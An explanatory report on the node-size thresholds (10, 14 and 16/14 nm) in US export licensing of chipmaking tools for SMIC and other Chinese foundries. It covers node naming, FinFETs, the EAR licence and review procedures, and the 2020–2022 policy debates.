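# Node-size thresholds in US export licensing of chipmaking equipment for Chinese foundries

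## Nodes, chipmaking tools and how a US export licence is decided

A node is a generation of chipmaking technology. The industry names nodes in nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre), and a smaller number means a newer generation with more transistors in the same area, so 7 nm chips are newer than 14 nm chips. US officials use these names to decide whether companies may sell chipmaking machines to China. A node-size threshold is the number at which the licensing decision changes. In December 2020, the Commerce Department set the threshold for SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, at 10 nm, while critics in Congress and the Pentagon wanted 14 or 16 nm. Since October 2022, rules covering all of China have used a 16/14 nm threshold.

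A node-size threshold is meant to slow China's production of chips for supercomputers and modern weapons without ending the large trade in machines that make older chips, such as those used in cars and washing machines. Officials who set or apply a threshold need to know what the node number refers to inside a factory, and exporters need to know how Washington handles their licence applications.

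### Foundries, fabs and their tools

A foundry is a company that makes chips designed by other companies. Qualcomm, for example, designs phone chips and pays foundries to make them. A chip factory is called a fab, and a large foundry runs several, often at different nodes.

SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation), founded in 2000 and based in Shanghai, is partly state-owned and had revenue of $9.33 billion in 2025. It announced volume production at 14 nm in November 2019 and has since reached 7 nm. In the third quarter of 2021, 28 nm and newer nodes brought in 18 per cent of its wafer revenue, and older nodes brought in the rest.

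Hua Hong Semiconductor, also based in Shanghai, is the second-largest Chinese foundry, with revenue of $2.4 billion in 2025. Its affiliate Shanghai Huali offers processes down to 28 and 22 nm.

A fab builds chips in layers on a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 200 or 300 mm across. A deposition tool lays down a thin film of metal or insulator. Another machine coats the film with a light-sensitive liquid, the resist, and a lithography tool projects a pattern of light onto it. The fab then develops the resist, which removes some of it, and an etching tool removes the film left uncovered. At other steps, an ion implanter fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts, and polishing machines flatten the surface for the next layer. Inspection tools look for particles, broken lines and misaligned layers. A wafer goes through this cycle dozens of times.

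Some of these machines are tied much more closely to a node than others. A lithography tool has a resolution, the finest pattern it can print, which gives some basis for arguing about which generations it serves. An implanter or deposition chamber has no comparable figure, and the same model may work on a 28 nm line in one fab and a 14 nm line in another.

Two kinds of lithography matter for advanced chips. DUV (deep ultraviolet) immersion machines print with 193 nm light through a film of water between the lens and the wafer. The water lets the lens focus light at steeper angles than air would, which sharpens the pattern. EUV (extreme ultraviolet) machines use 13.5 nm light. Air and glass absorb this light, so it travels through a vacuum and is focused by mirrors instead of lenses. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines and does not sell them to China.

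A fab without EUV can use multi-patterning to print lines closer together than one DUV exposure allows. In the simplest version, the fab prints and etches every second line, then the lines in between. In another version, it coats the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then removes the line, which leaves two narrow walls; a second round gives four. Samsung used triple patterning for a metal layer of its 10 nm process, and its 8 nm process used no EUV. Each extra pass takes time and adds a chance of misalignment. It also requires more etching and deposition, so a fab that lacks the best lithography tools depends more heavily on etching and deposition tools.

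Foundries switched from planar transistors to FinFETs at about the 16/14 nm node, close to the nodes in dispute. A voltage on a transistor's gate controls whether current flows through its channel. In a planar transistor the channel lies flat beneath the gate, and as engineers shortened it, more current leaked through when the transistor was off. A FinFET raises the channel into a thin fin and wraps the gate over three sides of it, which restores the gate's control of the current. Fins are visible under an electron microscope, whatever the maker calls its process. The US definition of an advanced logic chip refers to the 16/14 nm label but also covers any chip with non-planar transistors.

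### What the number in a node name measures

The number in a node's name once referred to a real length on the chip. Mark Bohr, writing as Intel's director of process architecture, explains in *Let's clear up the node naming mess* that companies named each node about 0.7 times the size of the last, giving the sequence 90, 65, 45, 32 nm. Shrinking a pattern to 0.7 in both directions leaves 0.49 of the area, so each new name meant roughly twice as many transistors in the same space. He writes that some companies have since abandoned the rule.

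People never quite agreed on which length a node's name referred to. Some took it to be the length of the transistor's gate, others the half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next. At the 65 nm node, a gate could be as short as 25 nm while neighbouring lines were more than 130 nm apart, so the name still roughly matched the half-pitch but no longer matched the gate length. Accounts of when the names lost all connection with physical dimensions range from 1997 to about 2011. On a 14 nm chip, for example, none of the gate length, gate pitch or metal pitch is 14 nm. A 2020 proposal for a new metric, whose abstract appears in EEJournal's *No More Nanometers*, describes minimum gate length as "all but obsolete" as a measure of progress. *The Node Is Nonsense* calls the node a number "so fundamentally meaningless" that the importance people attach to it rankles.

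Engineers can still measure pitch, the distance from the start of one feature to the start of the next. Gate pitch is the spacing of transistor gates, fin pitch is the spacing of fins, and metal pitch is the spacing of the finest wires that connect the transistors. The table lists these pitches for Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest foundry, and South Korea's Samsung.

| Node name | TSMC: gate / fin / metal pitch, nm | Samsung: gate / fin / metal pitch, nm |
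|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | about 117 / no fins / about 90 | about 113 / no fins / about 90 |
| 16 nm (TSMC), 14 nm (Samsung) | 88 / 45 / 70 | 78 / 49 / 67 |
| 10 nm | 66 / 36 / 44 | 68 / 42 / 51 |
| 7 nm | 57 / 30 / 40 | 54 / 27 / 36 |

The wires in Samsung's 10 nm chips are 16 per cent further apart than those in TSMC's 10 nm chips. Both companies had reported tighter spacing than the table shows (a metal pitch of 48 nm for Samsung and 42 nm for TSMC) before TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, measured the chips themselves.

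Intel's processes make the mismatch larger. Its 14 nm process has a gate pitch of 70 nm and a metal pitch of 52 nm. Their product, a rough measure of the area a transistor and its wiring take up, is 3,640 square nanometres, against 6,160 for TSMC's 16 nm process and 3,468 for Samsung's 10 nm process. Intel's 14 nm is thus within 5 per cent of Samsung's 10 nm. The two are less alike in transistor density, since Samsung fits about 52 million transistors into a square millimetre and Intel between 37 and 45 million, but a threshold at 10 nm would still put them on opposite sides for a fairly modest difference. SMIC's 14 nm process is at the less dense end of the range, with a gate pitch of 90 nm and about 30 million transistors per square millimetre.

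The pairing "16/14" also comes from naming. The industry's roadmap had expected the generation after 22 nm to be 16 nm, and that was the usual label until about 2011. TSMC kept 16, while Intel and Samsung used 14. Apple bought the A9 processor for its iPhone 6S from both Samsung, at 14 nm, and TSMC, at 16 nm. A rule that covered 14 nm but not 16 nm would have treated two versions of the same processor differently. Memory makers use the numbers differently, with "10 nm-class" DRAM (a computer's working memory) covering anything from 10 to 19 nm.

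Bohr proposed publishing transistor density instead. He told an Intel event that node names had become "a poor indicator of where a process stands", as New Electronics reported in *Intel fellow calls for standardised density metric*. Intel had a commercial reason to want the change, because its rivals' smaller node numbers made its own processes look older than they were. Density figures also depend on how transistors are counted, and those published for Intel's 10 nm process range from about 60 million to about 101 million transistors per square millimetre. A regulation that used density would therefore have to specify the counting method.

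### Licence requirements and review policies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The regulations apply to items in or from the United States and, through the foreign direct product rule, to some goods made abroad with US technology or containing US-designed parts.

An exporter may need a licence because of what the item is, who the buyer is or what the buyer will do with it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) classifies items by number on its Commerce Control List, and its Entity List names foreign companies, institutions and individuals that may not receive specified items without permission. The end-use rules for chipmaking are in section 744.23 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing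 equipment end use controls*. Under that section, an exporter needs a licence for any item subject to the EAR, however ordinary, if it knows that the item will help to develop or produce chips at an advanced-node fab in China. The same controls apply to Macau, and BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) cites the risk that goods might pass through Macau to the mainland.

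All of these are licence requirements, which oblige the exporter to apply for a licence but do not determine whether it will be granted. That depends on the review policy, the standard by which officials judge the application. The Bureau of Industry and Security's Entity List gives the licence requirement and the review policy in separate columns, and both vary from company to company. One entry may require a licence for everything subject to the EAR, another only for certain listed items. Reports that Washington has "banned" sales to a listed company often confuse the requirement with the review policy. Sales to a company can require a licence for every item subject to the EAR, yet many of the applications can succeed under its review policy.

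Two review policies matter most for chipmaking tools. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse the application unless the applicant makes an unusually strong case. Under case-by-case review, they weigh the particular item, buyer and use without that presumption. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated in November 2025) describe presumption of denial as the most common policy for listed entities. A node threshold can determine which review policy applies, as it does for SMIC, where applications on one side of the number face a presumption of denial and those on the other side get case-by-case review. It can also determine whether the exporter has to apply for a licence at all, as the 16/14 nm line does in section 744.23.

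That section has its own review policies. Officials presume denial for fabs in China, but presume approval if the end user has its headquarters in the United States or certain allied countries and no Chinese company owns a majority of it. They review case by case if a foreign-made item outside the licence requirement does the same job as the American one, reasoning that a refusal would cost the American seller a sale without depriving the fab of the tool. They also consider the level of technology, the customers, the compliance plans and any existing contracts. If more than one section applies to a company, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews the application under every applicable policy, so an exporter cannot pick the most lenient.

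Putting a company on the Entity List also does not automatically cover its separately incorporated subsidiaries or sister companies, though BIS warns exporters to check that they are not acting as fronts. In September 2025 BIS adopted a rule that would have extended listings to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed entities, but it suspended the rule for a year that November.

Instead of publishing a rule, BIS can act more quickly by sending an is-informed letter, which tells particular companies that a specific item, buyer or use now requires a licence. Section 744.23 allows such a notice when BIS sees an unacceptable risk that an item will end up in one of the uses the section covers. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration may give or direct the notice, which can be oral if a written version follows within two working days. Under several other sections of the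 EAR, including the one on military end users, a company that receives a notice while goods are in transit must stop them until it has a licence, but 744.23 is not on the list of sections to which this requirement applies.

The letters' main weakness is that they bind only their recipients. A company without a letter has no new obligation, even if it sells a rival version of the same machine, unless a general rule already covers it. In Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023), a lawyer complains that the items in these letters appear on no control list and that BIS does not treat them equally. The argument for the letters is that BIS can act quickly. In 2022 it sent them to chip companies before the rule of 7 October put similar requirements on the whole industry.

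### Who decides, and what happens when they disagree

An exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), but the Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review any application. *Part 750* of BIS's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) sets a time limit in calendar days for each stage of processing.

| Stage | How it decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| BIS, first look | Approves, gives notice that it intends to deny, returns the application, or refers it to the other departments | 9 days |
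| Departments | Each recommends approval, with or without conditions, or denial | 30 days |
| Operating Committee | The chair decides | 14 days, then 5 to appeal |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11 days, then 5 to appeal |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote, with the Secretary of Commerce in the chair | 11 days, then 5 to appeal |
| President | Decides | No limit in the EAR |

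The limits before the President's stage add up to 90 days, which is also the overall limit for resolving an application or sending it to him. The wait can be much longer, because the clock stops while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) seeks more information from the applicant, checks on the buyer, or waits for assurances from the buyer's government. The regulation sets a firm limit of 14 days for the Operating Committee, but BIS's *Operating Committee (OC)*, a short description of the body, describes the 14 days as an average.

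A department that recommends refusing a licence must give reasons and cite the statute and the regulation that support them. If it sends no such recommendation within 30 days, BIS treats it as having no objection. A Senate-confirmed official, or someone properly acting in such a post, must request an appeal to the Advisory Committee, and the head of the department must sign any appeal beyond it.

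Mi-Yong Kim chaired the Operating Committee from 2015 to June 2021. After leaving for private practice that year, she described what each department considers in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee*. Defense looks at whether an export would strengthen the recipient's military. Energy's expertise is in nuclear weapons, which is of little relevance to most etching machines, but its recommendation counts as much as any other department's. State considers relations with the country concerned. Commerce runs the system and contributes knowledge of the industry, including whether the buyer could get an equivalent tool elsewhere.

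The chair of the Operating Committee is a Commerce civil servant who must act as a neutral judge. The chair decides most cases alone after hearing from the four departments. Only a few categories, such as commercial communications satellites and certain jet-engine technology, go to a vote. The Advisory Committee, where political appointees sit, decides by majority vote, and a tie leaves the chair's decision standing. Defense therefore needs the support of two of the other three departments to overturn an approval, since one ally would produce only a tie.

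Critics who complain that Commerce can override the Pentagon are referring to this arrangement. Kim replies that the vast majority of the chair's decisions in recent years followed unanimous recommendations, and that the chair went against Defense only where the facts or the regulations did not support a denial. She is knowledgeable, but she is judging her own record, and outsiders cannot check her claim because the committee's discussions are closed. The claim of unanimity is also a little odd on its face, since a case goes to the committee because the departments disagree. They must have reached any unanimous recommendation after the case arrived there.

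Such disputes are rare overall. Kim estimates that about 1 per cent of applications reach the Operating Committee and that 5 to 10 per cent of its decisions go further, or 5 to 10 in every 10,000 applications. Those averages are a poor guide to SMIC's applications. After the rule changes of 2019 and 2020, cases involving listed companies took up much more of the committee's time, because the new rules did not make clear what officials should approve. In late 2021 Kim found it very difficult to predict the outcome of an SMIC application.

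A different body, the End-User Review Committee, decides what goes on the Entity List. Commerce chairs it, and the other members are State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Any member can propose adding or changing an entry, and according to the text of the EAR on CustomsMobile, the committee votes within 30 days unless all its members agree to wait. A department that loses the vote can take the matter to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy. The End-User Review Committee also sets the licence requirement and review policy for an entry where the underlying regulation doesn't specify them. A department that objects to a node threshold in a company's entry can therefore try to change the entry itself or contest individual licences under the existing wording. Kim recalls that officials at the Operating Committee routinely responded to the second approach by saying that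 a department that thought the policy wrong should get the regulation changed.

The applicant sees little of this process. If BIS intends to deny the application, it must notify the applicant in writing within five days of the decision. The notice must give the legal basis, the specific considerations behind the decision as far as national security allows, and any changes that might lead to approval. The applicant then has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS tells the applicant otherwise, the denial becomes final 45 days after the notice, and the applicant then has another 45 days to appeal.

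A licence covers only the items, uses and parties in the application, so a licence for a tool on one fab's 28 nm line does not authorise moving that tool to another fab. BIS relies on the applicant's statements when it grants a licence, and a false or misleading statement makes the licence void from the day of issue. BIS can also revoke any licence without notice.

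## Choosing the number: the cases for 10, 14 and 16 nanometres

The first US restrictions on sales to SMIC did not use a node number. In a letter dated 25 September 2020, BIS told suppliers that exports to SMIC and its subsidiaries carried "an unacceptable risk of diversion to a military end use", according to Bloomberg's *U.S. Imposes Restrictions on Exports to China's Top Chipmaker* (2020). Earlier that year, Commerce had told companies seeking military end-user licences for SMIC that they did not need them, according to Fox Business' *U.S. tightens exports to China's chipmaker SMIC, citing risk of military use*. Gulf Today's *US tightens exports to China's chip maker SMIC* (2020) reported that the Pentagon had been discussing with other agencies whether to blacklist the company, a harsher step than the letter.

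According to the law firm Hughes Hubbard (2020), the letters told certain exporters that the rule on military end users now applied to SMIC, so they needed a licence for any item on a list attached to the rule, and officials would presume denial of applications. The list covered most consumer phones and laptops because they contain encryption. Whether an exporter needed a licence depended on how BIS classified the item, not on the node of the fab that would use it.

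### The 10 nm line of December 2020

A node-size threshold first appeared on 18 December 2020, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added SMIC and ten related companies to the Entity List. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (BIS, 2020) requires exporters to get a licence before sending SMIC any item subject to the EAR. Officials presume denial for items "uniquely required" to make chips at "10 nanometers and below, including extreme ultraviolet technology", and review everything else case by case. BIS added 77 companies, institutions and people that day and set a presumption of denial on every item for 60 of them, so SMIC's terms were lighter than most.

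Commerce cited SMIC's ties to the Chinese military as grounds for the listing and its technical position as grounds for the 10 nm threshold. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* covers a press call that day in which one official claimed "hard evidence" that SMIC's customers were using its chips to support the military. Another official said SMIC was "primarily producing at higher, older legacy technology nodes" and "certainly would need a U.S. tool" to reach volume production at 10 nm or below, and called the limit "a forward-looking technology redline". Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said in a department press release that the aim was to stop SMIC using American technology "to enable indigenous advanced technology levels".

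The case for 10 nm was therefore that it would block SMIC's next step without affecting most of its existing business and its American suppliers' sales. Dorsey & Whitney (2021), another law firm, also read the criterion as aimed at cutting-edge technology. Hughes Hubbard compared it with BIS's handling of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, where officials were generally granting licences for goods that did not support 5G. The case for 10 nm depended, however, on SMIC being unable to take the next step with the tools it already had.

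### What SMIC was already making at 14 nm

The official was right about where SMIC's money came from. In the last quarter of 2019, the first in which SMIC (2020) reported any revenue from 14 nm, that node brought in 1.0 per cent of wafer revenue, or about $7.7 million, and the 28 nm node brought in 5.0 per cent. Two-thirds came from much older processes, at 55/65 nm and 150/180 nm. SMIC's new Shanghai fab for advanced nodes could process the equivalent of 3,000 wafers of 300 mm a month, about 1.5 per cent of the company's total capacity.

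A year later, SMIC's *Annual Report 2020* gave its installed FinFET capacity as 15,000 wafers, the target for the year. The first FinFET generation was in mass production, and the second was in risk production, when a foundry makes early wafers before fully proving the process. The 28 and 14 nm nodes together accounted for 9 per cent of wafer sales in 2020, and SMIC did not report them separately. Each of its node labels also covers any finer process down to the next node on its list. Because 14 nm was the last on the list, a figure for "14 nm" could include chips from a finer process.

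SMIC was also developing processes called N+1 and N+2, which used only DUV machines. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Wants China's SMIC to Stop Making 14nm Chips* counted both as finer than 10 nm and assumed in 2022 that the December 2020 limit had forced SMIC to cancel them, but SMIC went on to make 7 nm chips. In December 2020 the company was therefore much closer to crossing the 10 nm limit than its revenue suggested, and the claim that it would need another American tool to do so was the weakest part of the case for 10 nm.

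### The case for 16 nm

Three days after the listing, Representative Michael McCaul and Senator Marco Rubio asked Ross to move the limit to 16 nm. McCaul was the lead Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Rubio co-chaired a joint congressional and executive commission on China. The committee's *McCaul and Rubio Call for Strengthening of Entity List Rules for SMIC* (2020) prints their letter in full. The letter is mostly about the listing's wording. They objected that very few tools are "uniquely" required for one node and asked for "capable of producing" instead. They cited public comments by TSMC that nearly 95 per cent of the tools needed for chips below 10 nm can be reused from older generations. They also accused BIS of listing SMIC "for show and parochial commercial interests".

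The two men gave no reason for preferring 16 nm over other numbers. Their point about reused tools is a good argument for changing the wording, but it does little to settle where to set the threshold. They also pointed out that SMIC had announced no material adverse effect on its short-term operations, but a limit meant to stop future production would have had little short-term effect even if it had worked perfectly. Taiwan News, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, made the related complaint that SMIC's chips were mostly above 10 nm and so escaped the restriction, but Commerce had intended that result.

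In March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise it and the president, made a fuller case for 16 nm. It recommended that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands presume denial of export licences for equipment "capable of producing chips at the 16nm node and below" (quoted in van Gerven, *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China*). It singled out EUV and immersion DUV machines. The policy would cover all of China and be shared by the three main toolmaking countries, whereas McCaul and Rubio had asked for a change to one company's listing.

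The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence also had a clearer purpose. Its summary, *Technology Protection*, recommends controls to keep competitors from "AI capabilities that would grant them strategic or military advantages". The summary admits that such controls are hard to design, because military and commercial users need many of the same components, and warns that Commerce, State and the Treasury lacked the technical staff to do it well. The emphasis on immersion machines has lasted. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, still urges the United States and its allies to restrict China's purchases of older lithography machines.

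### The 14 nm proposal and the resistance at Commerce

By December 2021 the Defense Department was backing a plan to bar SMIC from equipment capable of making chips at 14 nm or below, according to Verdict's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. The National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, wanted the change, and State and Energy also supported it. Exporters had taken the existing wording to allow any tool that could also make older chips. One person told the *Journal* that the restriction had "effectively" turned into "language that has no meaning". Verdict and The Hindu both reported that some Commerce officials were trying to block the plan.

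Three departments wanted a new node-size threshold for SMIC, but Commerce could block the change alone in the End-User Review Committee. According to BIS's notice of December 2020, the committee can add a company to the Entity List by majority vote but can modify an entry only by unanimous vote. The other three could still appeal to a higher body or take the matter to the White House. The National Security Council scheduled a meeting of the departments' deputies for 16 December 2021.

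Commerce objected mainly to acting without allies. Leonard and King (2021), in *Shares of China's largest chipmaker sink to lowest close*, report that Defense and the National Security Council were ready to tighten the rules unilaterally. Commerce feared that this would shift sales to Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker, and to rivals in South Korea and Taiwan. Gina Raimondo, Ross's successor, told Bloomberg that a control is "not effective" if China can get the same equipment from an American ally. She also warned against "overly broad" measures that would cost companies the revenue they spend on research.

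A global chip shortage made the argument harder. Carmakers alone expected it to cost them more than $200 billion in sales, and China was the biggest market for chips because its factories made a large share of the world's electronic devices. McCaul replied that the licensing policy for SMIC had "nothing to do" with the shortage and that the question was whether to sell China's army the tools for making advanced chips.

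### The letters of July 2022

Seven months later the published limit for SMIC was still 10 nm. On 8 July 2022 (the date given in VOA's *U.S. Considers China Chip Making Halt*), Reuters reported that the administration was considering new restrictions on tools for advanced logic chips. The aim was to hold SMIC back without slowing the flow of chips into the world economy, according to Silicon UK's *US Mulls Fresh Restrictions On China's SMIC*. Che's *US mulls crippling ban on exports to Chinese chip makers* relayed a report that a wider ban could affect Hua Hong as well as SMIC.

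BIS then wrote to all the American makers of chipmaking equipment in the two weeks before 29 July, according to Jeong's *US Department of Commerce Orders China to Halt Exports of Semiconductor Equipment*. *Biden to hit China with broader curbs* (Freifeld and Alper, 2022) names Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA as recipients. Each recipient now needed a licence to ship equipment to any fab in China making advanced chips, whoever owned it. Lam's chief executive, Tim Archer, understood the letters to cover foundries but not memory chips, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times.

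Accounts of the letters differ on whether they covered 14 nm itself. Archer spoke of fabs "operating below 14 nanometers", KLA's chief executive of chips more advanced than 14 nm, and Freifeld and Alper of "sub-14 nanometer" processes. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said "at 14 nanometers or below". The difference matters because 14 nm was SMIC's most advanced process in acknowledged volume production, and only a limit that included 14 nm would have covered it.

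The letters may have changed less than the headlines implied. Bloomberg's sources said that Commerce had already refused many licences at 14 nm, that the financial effect would be small, and that the letters were partly an attempt to look tough. KLA reported no material impact, and Lam had already included the expected effect in its forecast for the next quarter. A Commerce spokesperson confirmed to Reuters that officials considered "the technology node for the proposed export" when judging applications. Case-by-case review lets officials refuse applications above a published threshold, so Commerce could apply something close to a 14 nm limit while the SMIC entry still specified 10 nm.

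Overall rejection numbers are consistent with that picture. BIS rejected 526 licence applications in 2021, up from 177 in 2020, according to ChinaFile. Those totals cover every kind of export, so they show that BIS had grown stricter, but not how it treated 14 nm fabs.

### The 16/14 nm rule of October 2022

Commerce intended from the start to turn the letters into a rule. A senior official told Freifeld and Alper that the department generally codifies restrictions imposed through is-informed letters. A rule would also bind companies that had received no letter. Clete Willems, a former trade official in the Trump administration, argued that the need to coordinate with allies favoured "broader regulations that others can replicate". Commerce's main worry in 2021 had been that foreign toolmakers would take the sales that American companies lost, and a published number gave American diplomats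 a specific limit to ask the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt.

The package also covered AI chips. In August 2022, Commerce had written to Nvidia and AMD, two American chip designers, telling them to stop shipping several AI processors to China without a licence. The restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment belong together because Chinese companies that can't buy AI chips abroad have more reason to get them made at home.

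BIS published the rules on 7 October 2022 and set the limit for logic chips at 16/14 nm, which made clear that the 14 nm node itself was covered. Including 16 nm also brought in TSMC's most advanced process in China. A limit of 14 nm alone would have missed that 16 nm process, even though its gates are slightly closer together than those of SMIC's 14 nm process.

### How well the reasons support each number

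The change to FinFETs is the best technical reason for setting the threshold at 16/14 nm. A 10 nm process uses the same type of transistor as a 14 nm process, packed more closely, but to move from 28 nm to 14 nm a foundry must learn to build a different type. After that, much of the work of reaching 10 nm is printing finer patterns. SMIC's accounts also report on FinFET and non-FinFET processes separately. With a threshold at 16/14 nm, inspectors can look for FinFETs under a microscope.

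A chip's transistor type does not indicate its use. Apple's iPhone 6S used FinFET chips in 2015, and FinFETs were fairly ordinary by 2022. A 16/14 nm limit covers phone processors of that kind as well as chips meant for supercomputers. Officials who choose this limit accept restricting some harmless production because the boundary is easy to identify.

The needs of AI support roughly the same threshold, though less firmly. Nvidia's V100, on which OpenAI trained GPT-3, was made on a 12 nm TSMC process, and its 2020 successor, the A100, on a 7 nm one. A 10 nm limit would have covered chips like the A100 but not chips like the V100, which were still in serious use when Commerce set the threshold. A limit at 14 or 16 nm covers both. For AI, the higher limits therefore add a margin, which loses value as developers move to newer processors.

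Supporters of a higher number also argue that a 14 nm fab makes it easier to reach 10 nm. Bloomberg reported that about 90 per cent of equipment carries over from one generation to the next, close to the 95 per cent in the McCaul and Rubio letter. If so, a foundry equipped for 14 nm already has most of what it needs for 10 nm. This is a serious objection to Commerce's redline, which let SMIC build up to the line with American tools. But the same reasoning applies at 28 nm. If 90 per cent of the tools carried over at each of the three steps from 28 nm to 7 nm, about 73 per cent of a 28 nm fab's equipment would still be useful at 7 nm. Anyone who relies on reuse to reject 10 nm therefore needs another reason to stop at 14 or 16 nm, and the obvious one is the change of transistor.

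SMIC's position in 2020 supports arguments for both a 10 nm and a 14 nm limit. The company had not reached 10 nm in volume production, so by choosing that number Commerce could restrict SMIC's future without disrupting current trade. But trade at 14 nm was still tiny, so stopping it then would have caused little disruption. The 14 and 28 nm nodes together rose from 6.0 per cent of SMIC's wafer revenue in late 2019 to 14.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2020 and 18.2 per cent a year later. Not all of that growth was at 14 nm, but the longer Washington waited, the more production a 14 nm limit would disrupt.

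A higher threshold costs toolmakers sales, but the evidence on how much is poor. Their calm in July 2022 doesn't establish the amount, because Commerce had apparently been refusing 14 nm licences for some time and the companies had adjusted. It is unknown what they would have earned under a genuine 10 nm policy. The risk of losing business to Tokyo Electron was also greatest if Washington acted alone. That is a reason to get allies to agree before raising the threshold, but it doesn't make 10 nm a better choice.

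The worry about ordinary chips has even less to do with the number. SMIC's 14 nm output in 2020 was too small to matter much to a global shortage. In February 2021, SMIC planned capital spending of $4.3 billion for the year, most of it to expand non-FinFET capacity, where its lines were full. None of that expansion was at or below 14 nm, so a 14 nm limit would have threatened it only if officials also refused tools that could make 14 nm chips, whatever the fab used them for. The danger to the supply of car chips therefore came from the proposed change of wording from "uniquely required" to "capable of", and McCaul was too quick to deny any connection with the shortage.

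### Chips in weapons

A more basic objection is that all three limits, if meant to weaken China's armed forces, seem to miss the chips those forces use most. Most chips in weapons come from older nodes, because military designers want proven parts and keep using them for decades. Commerce's evidence against SMIC raises the same problem. If SMIC was mainly producing at older nodes, the chips its customers were supplying to the military were probably older ones too, and the December 2020 policy left SMIC free to seek the tools to make more of them.

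Supporters of a threshold can reply that it targets advanced computing. Training a large AI model or simulating a weapon takes thousands of processors running together, and chips from older nodes need more silicon and electricity to do the same work. This was the commission's reasoning in 2021, and it explains why a tool limit and a limit on AI chips came in the same package. I can't read the 10 nm line as a defence against the military use of SMIC's existing products. A limit that cut off ordinary weapons chips would have to extend to about 180 nm, which would cover almost everything SMIC sells, including the chips in cars and household appliances.

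### What each number would have caught at SMIC

The table applies each threshold to SMIC's production in 2020. SMIC reported that 14 and 28 nm together made up 9 per cent of wafer revenue that year, so the 14 nm share is known only to be below 9 per cent. The 14 and 16 nm limits give the same result because SMIC listed no 16 nm process. The choice between 14 and 16 nm did matter for TSMC's fab in China.

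| Threshold | Who proposed or described it | Volume production caught | Development work caught | Share of 2020 wafer revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nm and below | Commerce, December 2020 | None reported | N+1 and N+2 | None reported |
| Below 14 nm | Lam and KLA, describing the July 2022 letters | None reported | 12 nm, N+1 and N+2 | None reported |
| 14 nm and below | Defense, December 2021; Bloomberg's sources on the July 2022 letters | 14 nm FinFET chips | 12 nm, N+1 and N+2 | Below 9% |
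| 16 nm and below | McCaul and Rubio, December 2020; the AI commission, March 2021 | 14 nm FinFET chips | 12 nm, N+1 and N+2 | Below 9% |

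## Tying a tool to the number: "uniquely required", "capable of" and use at an advanced fab

A node describes a whole manufacturing process with hundreds of steps, but an exporter applies to ship one machine that performs a few of them. A node-based rule therefore has to define how a machine must relate to the node for officials to refuse the shipment. In December 2020 the US government chose a test for SMIC that covered machines needed only for advanced chips. Critics wanted it to cover any machine that could help make such chips. By mid-2022 the Commerce Department was considering a test based on the fab where the machine would go.

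A hypothetical etcher, sold as the same model for 28, 14 and 7 nm lines, illustrates the differences. Buyers judge it by how straight it cuts, how evenly it works across a wafer and how little it damages the layer beneath, and none of those qualities corresponds to a node. A 7 nm fab may run it several times on a layer that needs only one etch at 28 nm, because multi-patterning splits the pattern into separate passes. The fabs use different settings, but the exporter's application describes the same product.

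### "Uniquely required"

The first test was in SMIC's Entity List entry, where the Bureau of Industry and Security told officials to presume denial for any item "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm or below, EUV technology included. The Bureau reviewed applications for other items case by case, but suppliers still needed a licence for them and could not use licence exceptions, which let exporters ship some controlled goods without applying. Tom's Hardware was therefore wrong to say in 2022 that American companies could sell SMIC equipment for 14 nm chips without a licence.

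The EAR do not define "uniquely required". Orrick's *The New "Uniquely Required" Standard of U.S. Export Licensing Policy for SMIC* (2021), a law firm's note to clients, starts from the EAR's definition of "required" for technology, which covers only technology "peculiarly responsible" for reaching a specified level of performance. Orrick's example is a car that can travel at 300 miles per hour. The car needs tyres and fuel, but only the engine is peculiarly responsible for the speed, so only the engine counts as required, even if it can also run at lower speeds. "Uniquely" must narrow this further or it would be redundant, so a uniquely required engine would be one that ran only at 300 miles per hour.

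By the same reasoning, a chipmaking item must be peculiarly responsible for production at 10 nm or below and unable to produce chips at any other node. The etcher fails the second test because it also works at 28 nm, and most deposition tools fail for the same reason. An inspection machine sensitive enough for 7 nm can also find the larger defects that matter at 28 nm, and foundries use DUV immersion scanners both above and below 10 nm. All of these machines would go to case-by-case review.

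The entry explicitly mentions EUV technology, so it covers EUV scanners, which foundries buy for their newest nodes, and probably also masks and resists designed for EUV light. Without that mention, a strict reading of "uniquely required" might have excluded even the scanners. They could print coarser patterns, although nobody would sensibly buy one for that purpose, and foundries have made 10 and 7 nm chips without EUV. The EUV scanner was the machine that most clearly fell under the presumption of denial, but SMIC could not buy one anyway. Tom's Hardware attributes this to the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 countries coordinate their controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses.

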